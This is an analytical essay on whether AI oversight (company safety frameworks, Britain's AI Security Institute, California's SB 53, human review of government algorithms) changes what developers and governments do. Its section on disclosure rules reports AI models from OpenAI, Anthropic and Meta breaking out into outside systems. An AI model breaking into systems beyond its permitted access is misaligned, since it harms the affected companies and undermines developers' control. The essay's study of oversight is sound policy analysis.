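# Does AI oversight constrain developers and governments?

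## Kinds of AI oversight, and how to tell whether one constrains

An AI oversight arrangement is any rule, body or procedure that lets someone outside a decision watch, judge or stop what a developer or government does with AI. Examples include a company's own safety policy, an institute that tests models before release, a law that makes developers report accidents, a court ruling on a piece of software, and a doctor who checks a machine's reading of a scan. Much of the public argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments both oversee these companies and use AI themselves.

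Critics hold that much of this oversight makes developers and officials look acceptable to the public without changing their conduct, which some critics call safety washing. Defenders hold that even weak oversight produces evidence, legal duties and pressure that change what companies and officials do. The two camps can disagree about the same published policy because they dispute whether it changed anyone's behavior.

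Using these terms loosely makes the disagreement worse. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control. Control works before or during a system's operation and aims to prevent a failure, as when the manufacturer of a medical infusion pump limits the range of doses it can deliver. Oversight happens at the level of management or policy, or after the event, and often consists of finding failures, fixing them and giving people incentives to avoid more. Oversight that aims to prevent failures still needs a control. For example, alerting an engineer to a misbehaving system prevents nothing unless someone can also stop the system.

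### Who watches whom

A developer may oversee itself. The large companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The overseer is at most a separate team within the company that decides whether to release the model. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that the companies define the risks, check themselves against their own standards and interpret the results, though several have delayed or restricted a model because of what their tests found.

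Some oversight comes from outside the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in November 2023, tests frontier models before their release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. Regulators also have legal powers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had authorised more than 1,250 AI medical devices by early 2025, can issue recalls or withdraw an authorisation. Legislatures question developers in public. In October 2026, a House of Commons committee heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain the safety concerns that had led them to leave, then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*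 (2026).

Governments face oversight too, from courts and legislatures. In *State v. Loomis* the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but required written warnings about its limits and barred judges from letting the score determine a sentence. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs another Commons committee, sent the minister for AI a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough and how the head of a public research agency could keep that post while working for Anthropic.

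In the smallest arrangement, one person reviews one output from a system run by a company or a public body. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans, highlights suspect regions and attaches a probability. A radiologist interprets the image and makes the decision, and a senior radiologist audits those decisions.

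Several bodies often oversee the same conduct. The political scientist Mark Bovens called this the problem of many eyes. Each body asks for different information and applies different criteria, so an agency can satisfy its auditors and still lose in court. People affected by the conduct have difficulty finding the right body to turn to. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) gives the example of a welfare claimant whose chance of redress may depend on a governor's office, an advisory council, a legislative committee and an agency's budget.

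### From information to action

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct, and another can ask questions, pass judgement and expose the first to consequences. Publishing information is not enough to meet this definition, since nobody in particular may be examining it. A penalty must be possible, but it need not be imposed each time. Papadopoulos's *An Interactionist View of Accountability* (2023) quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who distinguishes building the capability to sanction from applying it.

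For AI these ideas give four steps. The overseer has to

- get information, such as test results or a report of an accident;
- judge it against a standard, such as a limit on what a model may be able to do;
- have the authority to act on the judgement;
- act.

An oversight arrangement can be good at getting information and still have no authority. AISI is the clearest case. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had questioned the developers, praises the institute's work but states that it "is not a regulator". Companies cooperate by choice, and nothing guarantees that the institute will see a model before release or that anything will happen when its assessment differs from the company's. The committee lists ten gaps in British arrangements, at different steps of oversight. They include no statutory right of access to models,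 no definition of acceptable risk to judge them by, and no power to halt a deployment. The institute's access to information can also be interrupted. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount how, in autumn 2026, the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and access returned only after 17 days.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, reached a similar diagnosis. *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (MLex, 2026) summarises the institute's report, which found that the UK has strong technical capacity for testing AI models but that this capacity is disconnected from regulatory action. The institute wants a regulator that can compel access and set conditions for release. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government went part of the way in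 October 2026 by tabling a clause that would let it inspect AI companies, test their systems and apply sanctions if they refuse.

AISI may still change what developers do, since a developer that learns of a vulnerability may well fix it. Bovens observed that ombudsmen and audit offices are in a similar position. They usually cannot enforce their findings and depend on a parliament to put pressure on the minister. An overseer without enforcement power can still constrain if another body has that power and uses it.

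Other arrangements have different weaknesses. The Wisconsin court had the authority to restrict COMPAS but could not examine how the program worked, because its method was a trade secret. A proposed American framework would make developers submit models to a federal testing centre before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the centre could not block a model, and that developers could release one if the centre missed its deadline. How much the requirement constrains developers would then depend on how many testers the centre employs. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes the reverse problem in the White House's current control over model releases, which it calls a licensing regime in all but name, with standards that the public cannot see.

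An oversight body can have authority and still act late. Rost discusses the International Atomic Energy Agency, which many people propose as a model for AI. Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, years after the violations. Rost also grades six arrangements on their accountability, rating the FDA and the nuclear agency "strong" and the developers' voluntary commitments "failing". These are one analyst's grades, and they assess the oversight arrangements, not how far a device maker or an AI company changed its behaviour.

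The same steps apply to the person checking a single output. Gaube and colleagues argue that a reviewer needs enough understanding to recognise when to step in and enough control to do it. A badly designed arrangement gives the reviewer responsibility for harm without the means to prevent it, which creates an illusion of human control. Manheim and Homewood describe the extreme case, in which a person's job is to approve a decision the computer has already made.

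### Constraint as a comparison

Oversight constrains a company if the company acts differently than it would have without that oversight. Nobody can directly observe what the company would have done otherwise, so investigators have to reconstruct it from the company's plans, its earlier behaviour, or similar companies under different rules.

Evidence about oversight comes at three levels, and people on both sides slide between them.

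| Level | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The work of oversight itself | A report filed, a safety officer appointed, a test run |
| Conduct | What the company or agency does with AI | A release delayed, a safeguard added, a system withdrawn |
| Outcome | What happens to people | Fewer break-ins, fewer wrong diagnoses |

Activity is the easiest to count, but even that count may be low. *Between Niti and Nyaya* cites a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 AI requirements on the US federal government. The true share may be higher, because some agencies may have complied without leaving a public record. But even full implementation would not have shown constraint, because an agency can list every AI system it runs and keep running all of them. When a rule produces only such paperwork, scholars call this symbolic compliance.

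Figures on what developers do come closer to showing whether oversight constrains them. Smith reports research by the Centre for the Governance of AI in which developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Regulatory friction may be the cause, as Smith says, but a company can also launch late in a smaller market for commercial reasons, and the percentages don't show which explanation is right. They also don't show whether the delays made anyone safer.

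Oversight is meant to improve outcomes, but outcomes alone don't show whether it constrains anyone. Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which compares eight jurisdictions, calls for separate outcome evidence on public welfare. Yet successful cyberattacks may fall because the victims patched their software, even if no AI company changed its behavior. A constraint on one company may also fail to reduce harm if attackers switch to another company's model.

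### Three traps in the evidence

Political scientists ran into the comparison problem when they asked whether treaties change what states do. Governments mostly keep the treaties they sign. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued, against more optimistic readings, that high compliance often results from treaties that ask for little more than states would have done anyway. Companies can write their promises in the same way. If a developer already hires outsiders to attack its models before release and then pledges to do so, it can keep the pledge without changing anything it does. A better test comes later, when a competitor is about to launch and keeping the pledge would put the developer at a disadvantage.

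Those who volunteer for oversight also differ from those who do not. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether states comply with a treaty because it compels them or because of the conditions that led them to sign. Suppose, for example, that companies that sign a testing pledge test nine models in ten, and companies that do not sign test four in ten. If the signers are cautious companies that would have tested eight in ten without the pledge, then one model of the five-model difference is due to the pledge and four are due to the companies' own caution.

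Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that the problem was real but disputed von Stein's statistics and conclusion. They argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence that willing states sign first does not prove that signing has no effect. In the invented case, the pledge produced one extra test in every ten models, which is a small constraint.

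Both of these errors make oversight look stronger than it is. The remaining error makes it look weaker, because violations that oversight deters don't appear in enforcement records. Bovens observed that many actors anticipate a bad verdict and adjust their policies beforehand. A regulator that has never issued a fine may therefore be inactive, or it may be so credible that nobody tests it. Since a lack of fines doesn't prove deterrence, evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as plans that a company dropped shortly after a rule took effect, or products that it changed only where the rule applied.

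### An invented example

A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, publishes a safety framework in March. It has the usual contents, which *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes as an outline of severe risks and the mitigations and security measures that address them. Larkfield promises that before each release it will let the model try 20 times to break into a simulated company network. If the model succeeds more than twice, Larkfield will not release it until new safeguards bring the number down.

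In August the next model succeeds five times. Larkfield delays the launch from 1 September to 15 October and adds a filter that refuses requests for help with intrusions. On a second test the model succeeds once. The company releases it and cites the episode as proof that the framework works.

The framework and the test reports are activity. The delay and the filter are conduct, and so could be constraint. To say that the framework caused them, an investigator would want to observe most of the following:

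- Before the test, Larkfield had a dated plan to launch on 1 September without the filter.
- Messages from August show staff giving the framework's limit as the reason to wait, preferably over a colleague's objection.
- Nothing else explains the change. The company had enough computing power to launch on time, for instance, and no law or large customer was already demanding the filter.
- Larkfield had released a model with similar scores before it had a framework, or a comparable company without one did.
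- Waiting cost the company something, and it did not respond by quietly raising the limit from two successes to six.
- Someone outside Larkfield saw the raw results and repeated the test with the filter in place.

The plan and the messages are the strongest evidence because they come closest to showing what would have happened without the framework. They may show that it affected one decision but not another. If the filter was always on the schedule but the October date was not, the framework constrained the timing of the release but had no effect on the safeguard.

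A clean test result would not show that the framework had no effect. Engineers might have removed a risky feature in June because they expected it to fail the test in August, in which case the framework changed the product two months before there was any result to publish. Evidence of that, like the September launch plan, would be in Larkfield's own files. An outsider who has only the framework and the announcement of the delay can tell that the company kept its promise, but not whether the promise changed what it did.

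## The case that oversight legitimises developers and governments

A company may gain public trust by keeping a safety promise that doesn't change anything it does. Critics of AI oversight think this happens often and suits the companies and agencies involved.

The suspicion that oversight legitimises those it oversees is much older than AI. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney, soon to become US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. Olney wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal" (reprinted in Carpenter and Moss, *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, 2014). He expected the commission to side with the railroads more as it aged, and to shield them from harsher laws.

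### How a procedure can take the place of a restriction

Critics argue that when people worry about some use of AI, the company or agency responsible adopts a visible procedure, such as a review board or a human check, and cites it as proof that the matter is under control. They say pressure for stricter rules then falls and the activity continues much as before.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, took several of these steps with its Family Screening Tool, a program that estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years. Child welfare staff see the estimate when they decide which families to investigate. Critics feared that the program would in effect make the decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes the county's answer that supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions". The county also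 said the tool had few if any unintended bad effects, because staff were willing to use their own judgement.

The county's statements document the worry, the procedure and its use as a defence. They don't show that anyone stopped objecting, or that the county would have dropped the program if it couldn't have pointed to its supervisors. Much of the critical literature also lacks this evidence for the fourth step, and experiments on public attitudes could supply some of it.

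### Why organisations build procedures that do little

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations adopt many of their offices and rules because society regards them as proper, rather than to coordinate work. The paper uses this to explain why researchers keep finding broken rules, unimplemented decisions and inspections too vague to matter. A firm with a safety department looks responsible and has a defence against charges of negligence, whether or not the department makes anyone safer. Looking responsible brings support and money, which help the firm survive.

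But the official procedure often fits the actual work badly. Checking closely would only create a public record of the mismatch, so managers let procedure and work diverge. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling and listed its symptoms: vague goals, little data on results, work left to professionals whom nobody inspects, and ceremonial evaluation. Everyone assumes everyone else is acting in good faith. Nobody has to lie for this to happen, and staff may work hard behind the scenes to make things go well.

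Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mostly where outsiders have trouble judging the product. They noted that customers and governments can inspect a car but cannot as easily discredit a high school graduate. Users of a frontier AI model quickly find out whether it writes working code, but most of them cannot tell whether it would help someone build a weapon. On this theory, a developer's safety work is more likely to be ceremonial than the rest of its business.

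Power's *The Audit Society* describes the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as it spread from company accounts to medicine, technology, teaching and the environment. Power attributes this growth to political demands for accountability and calls the resulting audits "rituals of verification". Auditors often examine an organisation's system for checking its work rather than the work itself, and organisations learn to produce records that auditors can check. An auditor could confirm that an AI developer ran every test in its safety framework without assessing whether those tests would catch a dangerous model.

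Courts can also accept the appearance of compliance. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work, but neither it nor the related statutes told employers to set up any particular office or policy. Employers responded with grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and equal-opportunity offices. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found that companies, and later judges, came to see these as symbols of compliance. They use the term legal endogeneity for this process, in which the organisations that a law governs help decide what obeying it means.

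Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, then asked whether this affected who won. They analysed a representative sample of federal discrimination rulings from the Act's first 35 years. Employers were much more likely to win when judges took the existence of a policy as a sign that no discrimination had occurred, without examining whether the policy worked. The pattern was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees, so sympathy for employers is a poor explanation. Some of the gap may still reflect weak cases, in which judges saw little reason to examine the policy closely.

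AI law similarly leaves room for those it regulates to define its terms. Manheim and Homewood observe that the EU's AI Act assumes human oversight is effective without offering evidence, and leaves standards bodies to work out what meaningful oversight requires. A court later deciding whether a company took enough care may look to the offices and documents that have become normal in the industry.

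### Capture, and who gains from a licence

Olney wanted a weak regulator, but in 1971 the economist George Stigler described one more useful to industry. He argued that regulation is "acquired by the industry" and serves mainly the industry's interests, as Carrigan and Coglianese recount in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Businesses obtain rules in a kind of political market. Carrigan and Coglianese explain elsewhere that businesses can use these rules to keep competitors out.

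Some critics apply this argument to proposals for licensing advanced AI. Suppose a licence costs $20 million in testing, security and legal work. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $10 billion, but half for a start-up with revenue of $40 million. The large developer could look responsible by publicly supporting the licence, and face fewer rivals once it is required.

Olney's and Stigler's accounts are hard to reconcile, because a nominal regulator changes little, whereas a licence that keeps out competitors changes a lot, at least for the competitors. Someone who calls the same AI licensing scheme both toothless and a barrier to entry has to say which requirements have no real effect and which ones do. Both charges could be true if the scheme required expensive paperwork but didn't require developers to make their models safer.

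Carpenter and Moss think scholars diagnose capture far too readily. They point out that Olney's letter records what one interested lawyer predicted and is no evidence of what the commission did. They make a similar complaint about the economist W. Kip Viscusi's work on cotton dust. Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to federal dust limits once they had paid to comply, and concluded that the firms valued the limits as an obstacle to newcomers. But the limits may also have survived because American rules are hard to change, or because the public liked them.

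Similarly, a large AI company's support for a licence is compatible with both capture and a belief that the technology is dangerous. Lobbying records would help to decide between these explanations, as would evidence that start-ups gave up because of the cost, or that requirements burden small developers without reducing any identifiable risk.

An essay in ProMarket on the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article rejects his thesis, arguing that industry does not usually acquire regulation and that regulators' beliefs about the consequences of a rule matter a great deal. It says researchers should find out where regulators get those beliefs. This offers little reassurance about AI, because an agency that depends on developers for access to models may come to share their view of the risks even if no one has bought its support.

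### From ethics washing to safety washing

In the late 2010s companies and governments published many principles for ethical AI, and critics began to call the practice ethics washing. The researcher Ben Wagner described ethics as an escape from regulation. In 2019 Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, accused the group of ethics washing because its guidelines no longer contained "red lines", the uses of AI that he had wanted them to rule out. He thought that industry encouraged ethical debate to buy time. The first of the seven requirements in the published guidelines is human agency and oversight.

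Metzinger's complaint is more useful evidence than most, because he could compare the guidelines with a stricter version the group had discussed.

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti generalised the charge in 2020. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) summarises this line of work as holding that ethics washing occurs when ethics serves a company's reputation and stops being a binding constraint. Bietti also warned against "ethics bashing", which is dismissing moral argument altogether because companies misuse it.

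The vocabulary has since shifted from ethics to risk and safety. Wilfley and colleagues counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 articles used "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced the appointment of a compliance officer whose previous job title contained the word. In 2024, the site's articles mentioned ethics seven times, risk 386 times and safety 687 times.

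This may be why critics now speak of safety washing. The counts suggest that OpenAI chose its own terms for the public discussion, in which catastrophic risk has a larger place than, say, lost jobs or unfair treatment. They don't establish that OpenAI was guilty of safety washing, because a company that did a lot of safety work would also write about safety a lot, and one could write about ethics every day without acting on it.

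### Green's survey of human review

Green develops the argument about governments most fully. He surveys 41 documents on human review of algorithms that governments use: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten texts about the Allegheny program and the risk scores that American criminal courts use.

| Approach | Documents | Weakness, according to Green |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | An agency can escape the rule by adding a nominal reviewer |
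| Stress the official's discretion | 14 | Officials often override the machine when it is right and follow it when it is wrong |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines the term precisely, and its usual ingredients do not reliably help |

Green first argues that reviewers can't do the job these policies give them. He cites research by Fussey and Murray, who found that police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several American jurisdictions made the opposite mistake, often rejecting a program's advice to release a defendant and so keeping more people in jail. Explanations of how a program reached its answer can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Green also sees a problem in the task itself, since agencies buy these programs because they predict better than staff, and then ask the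 same staff to catch the programs' mistakes. A later section covers experiments on human reviewers that bear on how general these failures are.

The second claim depends on the first. If reviewers can't protect anyone, Green argues, policies that rely on them create "a false sense of security in adopting algorithms". Such policies also give agencies someone to blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software matched him to the wrong face. The companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the officers who used it. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. In a milder case, Austria's employment service praises its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but when people object, it calls the algorithm a "second opinion" for staff to review.

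The strongest part of Green's article is its reading of *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin court upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the COMPAS score. But there is no reason to show a judge a score that may not alter any sentence, and if it may alter one, the court should have made sure it was good enough to do so. The court avoided choosing between these positions by relying on the judge's discretion.

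Many experiments by different researchers support the first claim, but the evidence for the second is weaker. Green mostly cites statements in which officials use human review to defend a program, and these don't show whether the program would have survived without that defence. *Loomis* is an exception, because the court allowed the score only on the condition that the judge kept discretion.

Green's argument is also narrower than some who cite it assume. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person judging an algorithm's individual outputs, such as one risk score, so his survey is not evidence that regulators or outside testers of frontier models are equally ineffective. He proposes keeping oversight but moving it earlier. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, produce evidence that its reviewers can do their job, and win public approval.

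### Where nobody could do the overseeing

Manheim and Homewood reach a similar conclusion by considering system design. Supervision can prevent harm only if someone notices a failure, understands it and acts before the damage occurs. A car's fuel injection works too fast for any human to do this, but that matters little because engineers know the system completely and can build its limits in.

General-purpose AI often lacks both safeguards. When a language model changes a large program, tests can catch some errors, but a person watching the changes often can't foresee their effects, and the program's own developers may not be able to either. A company that releases a model's weights publicly generally can't oversee how others use the model, and those users can remove its safeguards with further training. Advanced systems may also fail in ways nobody has anticipated, so a supervisor would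 not know what to look for. Since the paper appeared in July 2025, developers have given such systems longer and more independent tasks, which makes it harder to rely on human supervision.

Manheim and Homewood object to claims of oversight that nobody can assess, though they do not accuse developers of lying. They say a developer should state, for each risk, which oversight method it uses, what part people play, what conditions the method depends on and how it can fail. Without documentation that outsiders can review, they write, claims of oversight are indistinguishable from "performative safety-washing". They put teams that define no risks and publish nothing at the bottom of their five-level scale, and treat any safeguards those teams have as safety washing.

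This is a strict use of the term, since an undocumented safeguard may still work. It makes sense as a rule about the burden of proof, under which a developer gets no credit for protection it can't explain. But Meyer and Rowan's theory also gives a reason to worry about the remedy, because a completed form is itself a formal structure. A company can give convincing answers that are false, so the form helps only if someone with access to the system checks them.

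### Sincere staff without authority

Oversight can legitimise an organisation without constraining it, even when nobody there is being hypocritical. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) describes organisations that believe in their safety structures but stop acting on the concerns raised through them. The paper uses "ethics suppression" to mean oversight that exists formally but has little practical effect on decisions. Competition shortens the time for review, responsibility is scattered among engineering, legal, policy and product teams, and the people who raise concerns can advise but cannot delay a launch.

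Frimpong compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Google published AI principles in 2018 and built teams to apply them, then dismissed the prominent ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and restructured its responsible-innovation work. At OpenAI, he points to the departure of leading safety researchers and the 2023 leadership crisis. At Meta, he argues, oversight tended to respond to problems after deployment.

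The explanation is plausible, but the study can't establish it. Frimpong worked alone from public documents, without interviews or internal records, as he acknowledges. He also chose companies that had both strong competitive pressure and a documented controversy over governance. The comparison can't show that competition was responsible, because it includes no company free of that pressure and none chosen because its reviewers had prevailed. Microsoft is a particularly hard case for the explanation, since Frimpong found less visible conflict and more mature procedures there. He takes the company as a sign that even good structures are at risk, but it could just as easily be a sign that good structures help.

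### Three different charges

Critics often fail to separate three claims that each need their own evidence: that oversight isn't meant to constrain anyone, that it is meant to but can't, and that it does harm by displacing something better.

| Charge | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Insincere | Internal messages about deflecting criticism; lobbying against a binding version of the same promise | The company keeps the promise at real cost when nobody outside would have noticed a breach |
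| Sincere but powerless | Managers repeatedly overrule reviewers, or launch before they finish | Reviewers delay or stop a release that managers wanted |
| Displaces something better | A stricter rule had real support and lost it because officials pointed to the weaker arrangement | The weaker arrangement led to the stricter rule, or places without it did no better |

Metzinger mainly makes the first charge, and partly the third. Frimpong makes the second. Green combines the second and third, arguing that reviewers fail and that their presence lets agencies avoid the harder question of whether to use the algorithm.

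The charges call for different remedies. If a safety team is sincere but powerless, its company or a regulator can give it the authority to delay a launch. An insincere company would probably need outside enforcement. Only the third charge implies that people might be better off without the existing arrangement, and it is the hardest to prove because critics must show that the better rule was a real possibility. Comparing a weak testing agreement with an ideal law that no legislature was about to pass shows only that the agreement is weak, which its supporters may already concede.

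### Earned trust, and a charge that fits everything

Oversight can make an activity look acceptable because it has made the activity better, so evidence that a procedure increased public trust does not by itself show that the public was misled. Green reports an evaluation which found that staff in Allegheny County were able to override many of the program's errors. The county's reassurance therefore had some basis, even though the case otherwise closely fits the critics' account.

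A better question is whether trust would fall if the procedure stopped working. Trust could fall in Allegheny, provided somebody keeps measuring how many errors the staff catch. Where an agency doesn't collect these figures, its reviewers could become useless without anyone noticing. Meyer and Rowan's point about missing data on results is useful because an outsider can check whether the data exist without guessing at anyone's motives.

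The critique also tends to fit any arrangement. By its logic, a company without a safety policy is reckless, one with a policy is using it to improve its reputation, and one that hires a respected critic to enforce the policy is doing the same more skilfully. If every arrangement confirms the critique, it can't help anyone decide which arrangements to keep. Moss and Carpenter reach a similar view of capture, concluding that it is a matter of degree and has more than one dimension.

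Research on employment discrimination helps here because it found that some arrangements that made employers look good worked better than others. Krieger and colleagues cite work showing that diversity training and networking programmes did little for women and minorities. Agreements that set goals and timetables for hiring or promotion, and under which the government held employers to account, did put more of them into management. For AI, this suggests that a safety framework with a numerical limit deserves more confidence than a promise of appropriate care, as long as someone outside the company can check the number and impose consequences if the company exceeds it.

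## The case that imperfect oversight still changes behaviour

One can accept that today's AI rules are weak and still think they are worth having. The main current statement of this view is *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and 11 colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It examines California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state.

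Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that a legislature acting now may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their solution is a law that produces evidence for later laws. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then check their claims. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Tino Cuéllar led for the state's governor.

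Checking is the hard part, and the Carnegie team writes that California still has to strengthen its means of evaluating models and make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They expect more legislation, and say that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". New York and Illinois already have similar frameworks. Their defence of SB 53 is therefore partly a prediction about what governments will do next, which is hard to judge little more than a year after the law passed.

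### How a weak rule can bind

A duty to disclose can reveal information that a company would otherwise keep private. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, called SB 53 a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". Publishing a test result doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model, but a customer can read it and ask for a safeguard, and a legislator can raise it at a hearing. The duty may also matter inside the company, because somebody has to find out what happened before anyone can report it, and a court can later ask for the document.

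Disclosure rules apply only to the incidents they define. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to a State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, but the law's disclosure rules did not cover the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI announced it anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. One company's disclosure may have prompted the others, but SB 53 did not require any of them.

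A law can also penalise companies for breaking their promises. Breaking a voluntary commitment may only embarrass a company, but SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance, so breaking the same commitment can now lead to a penalty. American privacy regulation grew in a similar way. Few statutes told companies how to handle personal data, but the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that broke its own privacy policy.

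An early test of this route came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that the framework required particular safeguards at that level and accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

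A year earlier, the Midas Project could only have accused OpenAI of bad faith. But the dispute also suggests that companies might respond to enforceable promises by writing vaguer ones. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law requires little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it. A company may also change the plan as it goes.

Outside rules can also give safety staff more influence. Frimpong described reviewers who can advise on a launch but can't delay it. A reviewer who can say that a launch would break the law has a stronger argument than one who can only call it unwise. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) quotes a nursing home administrator on the value of government inspectors: "Without them we'd have no power with the proprietor." Braithwaite also watched safety directors at coal mines take an inspector aside, explain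 that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and then show the inspector the problem and the files that documented it.

Bamberger and Mulligan, in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, found something similar in companies that handle personal data. They interviewed chief privacy officers and concluded that critics were largely right that American privacy law was weak as written. But they also found that the Federal Trade Commission, campaigners, the press and a growing profession of privacy officers had pushed companies to go beyond consent forms and try to prevent uses of data that would violate customers' expectations. Peers regarded the interviewees as industry leaders, so the study is a better guide to good practice than to ordinary practice.

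In *The modern privacy function balancing strategy with the operational*, Mulligan and Bamberger say that a legal requirement to appoint a privacy officer is unlikely to work by itself, because much of the officer's daily work depends on being a trusted insider. Employees who report problems to the state also need protection. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group it protects.

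Finally, a weak law can leave behind offices and legal definitions that a stronger policy can use. According to figures that Ayres and Braithwaite collected, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration imposed no penalties above $100,000 under Presidents Nixon and Ford, four under Carter, none in Reagan's first term, and 57 in his second, 14 of them above $1 million. Because the agency already existed, officials could toughen enforcement without having to create one. The same figures show that an agency can also sit nearly idle for years.

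Something like this may be happening in California, which has to revisit SB 53 every year. Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, which had once fought the law, asked the state to toughen it. On 7 December legislators introduced AB 1, which builds on SB 53. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who supports the bill, writes in *RTFB* (2026) that it brings the law closer to what it should have been originally. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes a proposal to station independent auditors inside the companies.

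These bills have not become law, and the July break-in may explain them better than SB 53 does. The evidence for SB 53's influence would be stronger if the bills relied on its offices and definitions, or if states without such a law did less after the break-in.

### What a violation has to cost

The fine needed to deter a company depends on how often the authorities catch offenders. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace the economic analysis of penalties to eighteenth-century writers, especially Jeremy Bentham, and to a 1968 article by Gary Becker that put it in formal terms. In the simplest case, the authorities catch every offender, so people commit a harmful act only if they gain more from it than they pay in fines. The best fine then equals the harm, because people will go ahead only when their gain exceeds the harm to others. If the authorities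 catch one offender in ten, the fine has to be ten times the harm to have the same effect.

For a company that also cares about its reputation, the condition for compliance is

*G* < *p* × *F* + *R*

where *G* is the gain from a violation, *p* the chance of a penalty, *F* the size of the penalty and *R* the expected cost to the company's reputation.

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires another month of tests, and skipping them would gain the company $50 million by keeping a release on schedule. The company puts the chance of a penalty at 10 percent. If the law caps the penalty at $1 million, the expected cost of skipping the tests is $100,000, or one five-hundredth of the gain. Better detection would not deter the company, because it would come out $49 million ahead even if a penalty were certain.

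If the chance of being penalised is 10 percent, only a penalty above $500 million deters the company. Some European laws set maximum fines as a share of turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, a 3 percent fine would be $600 million.

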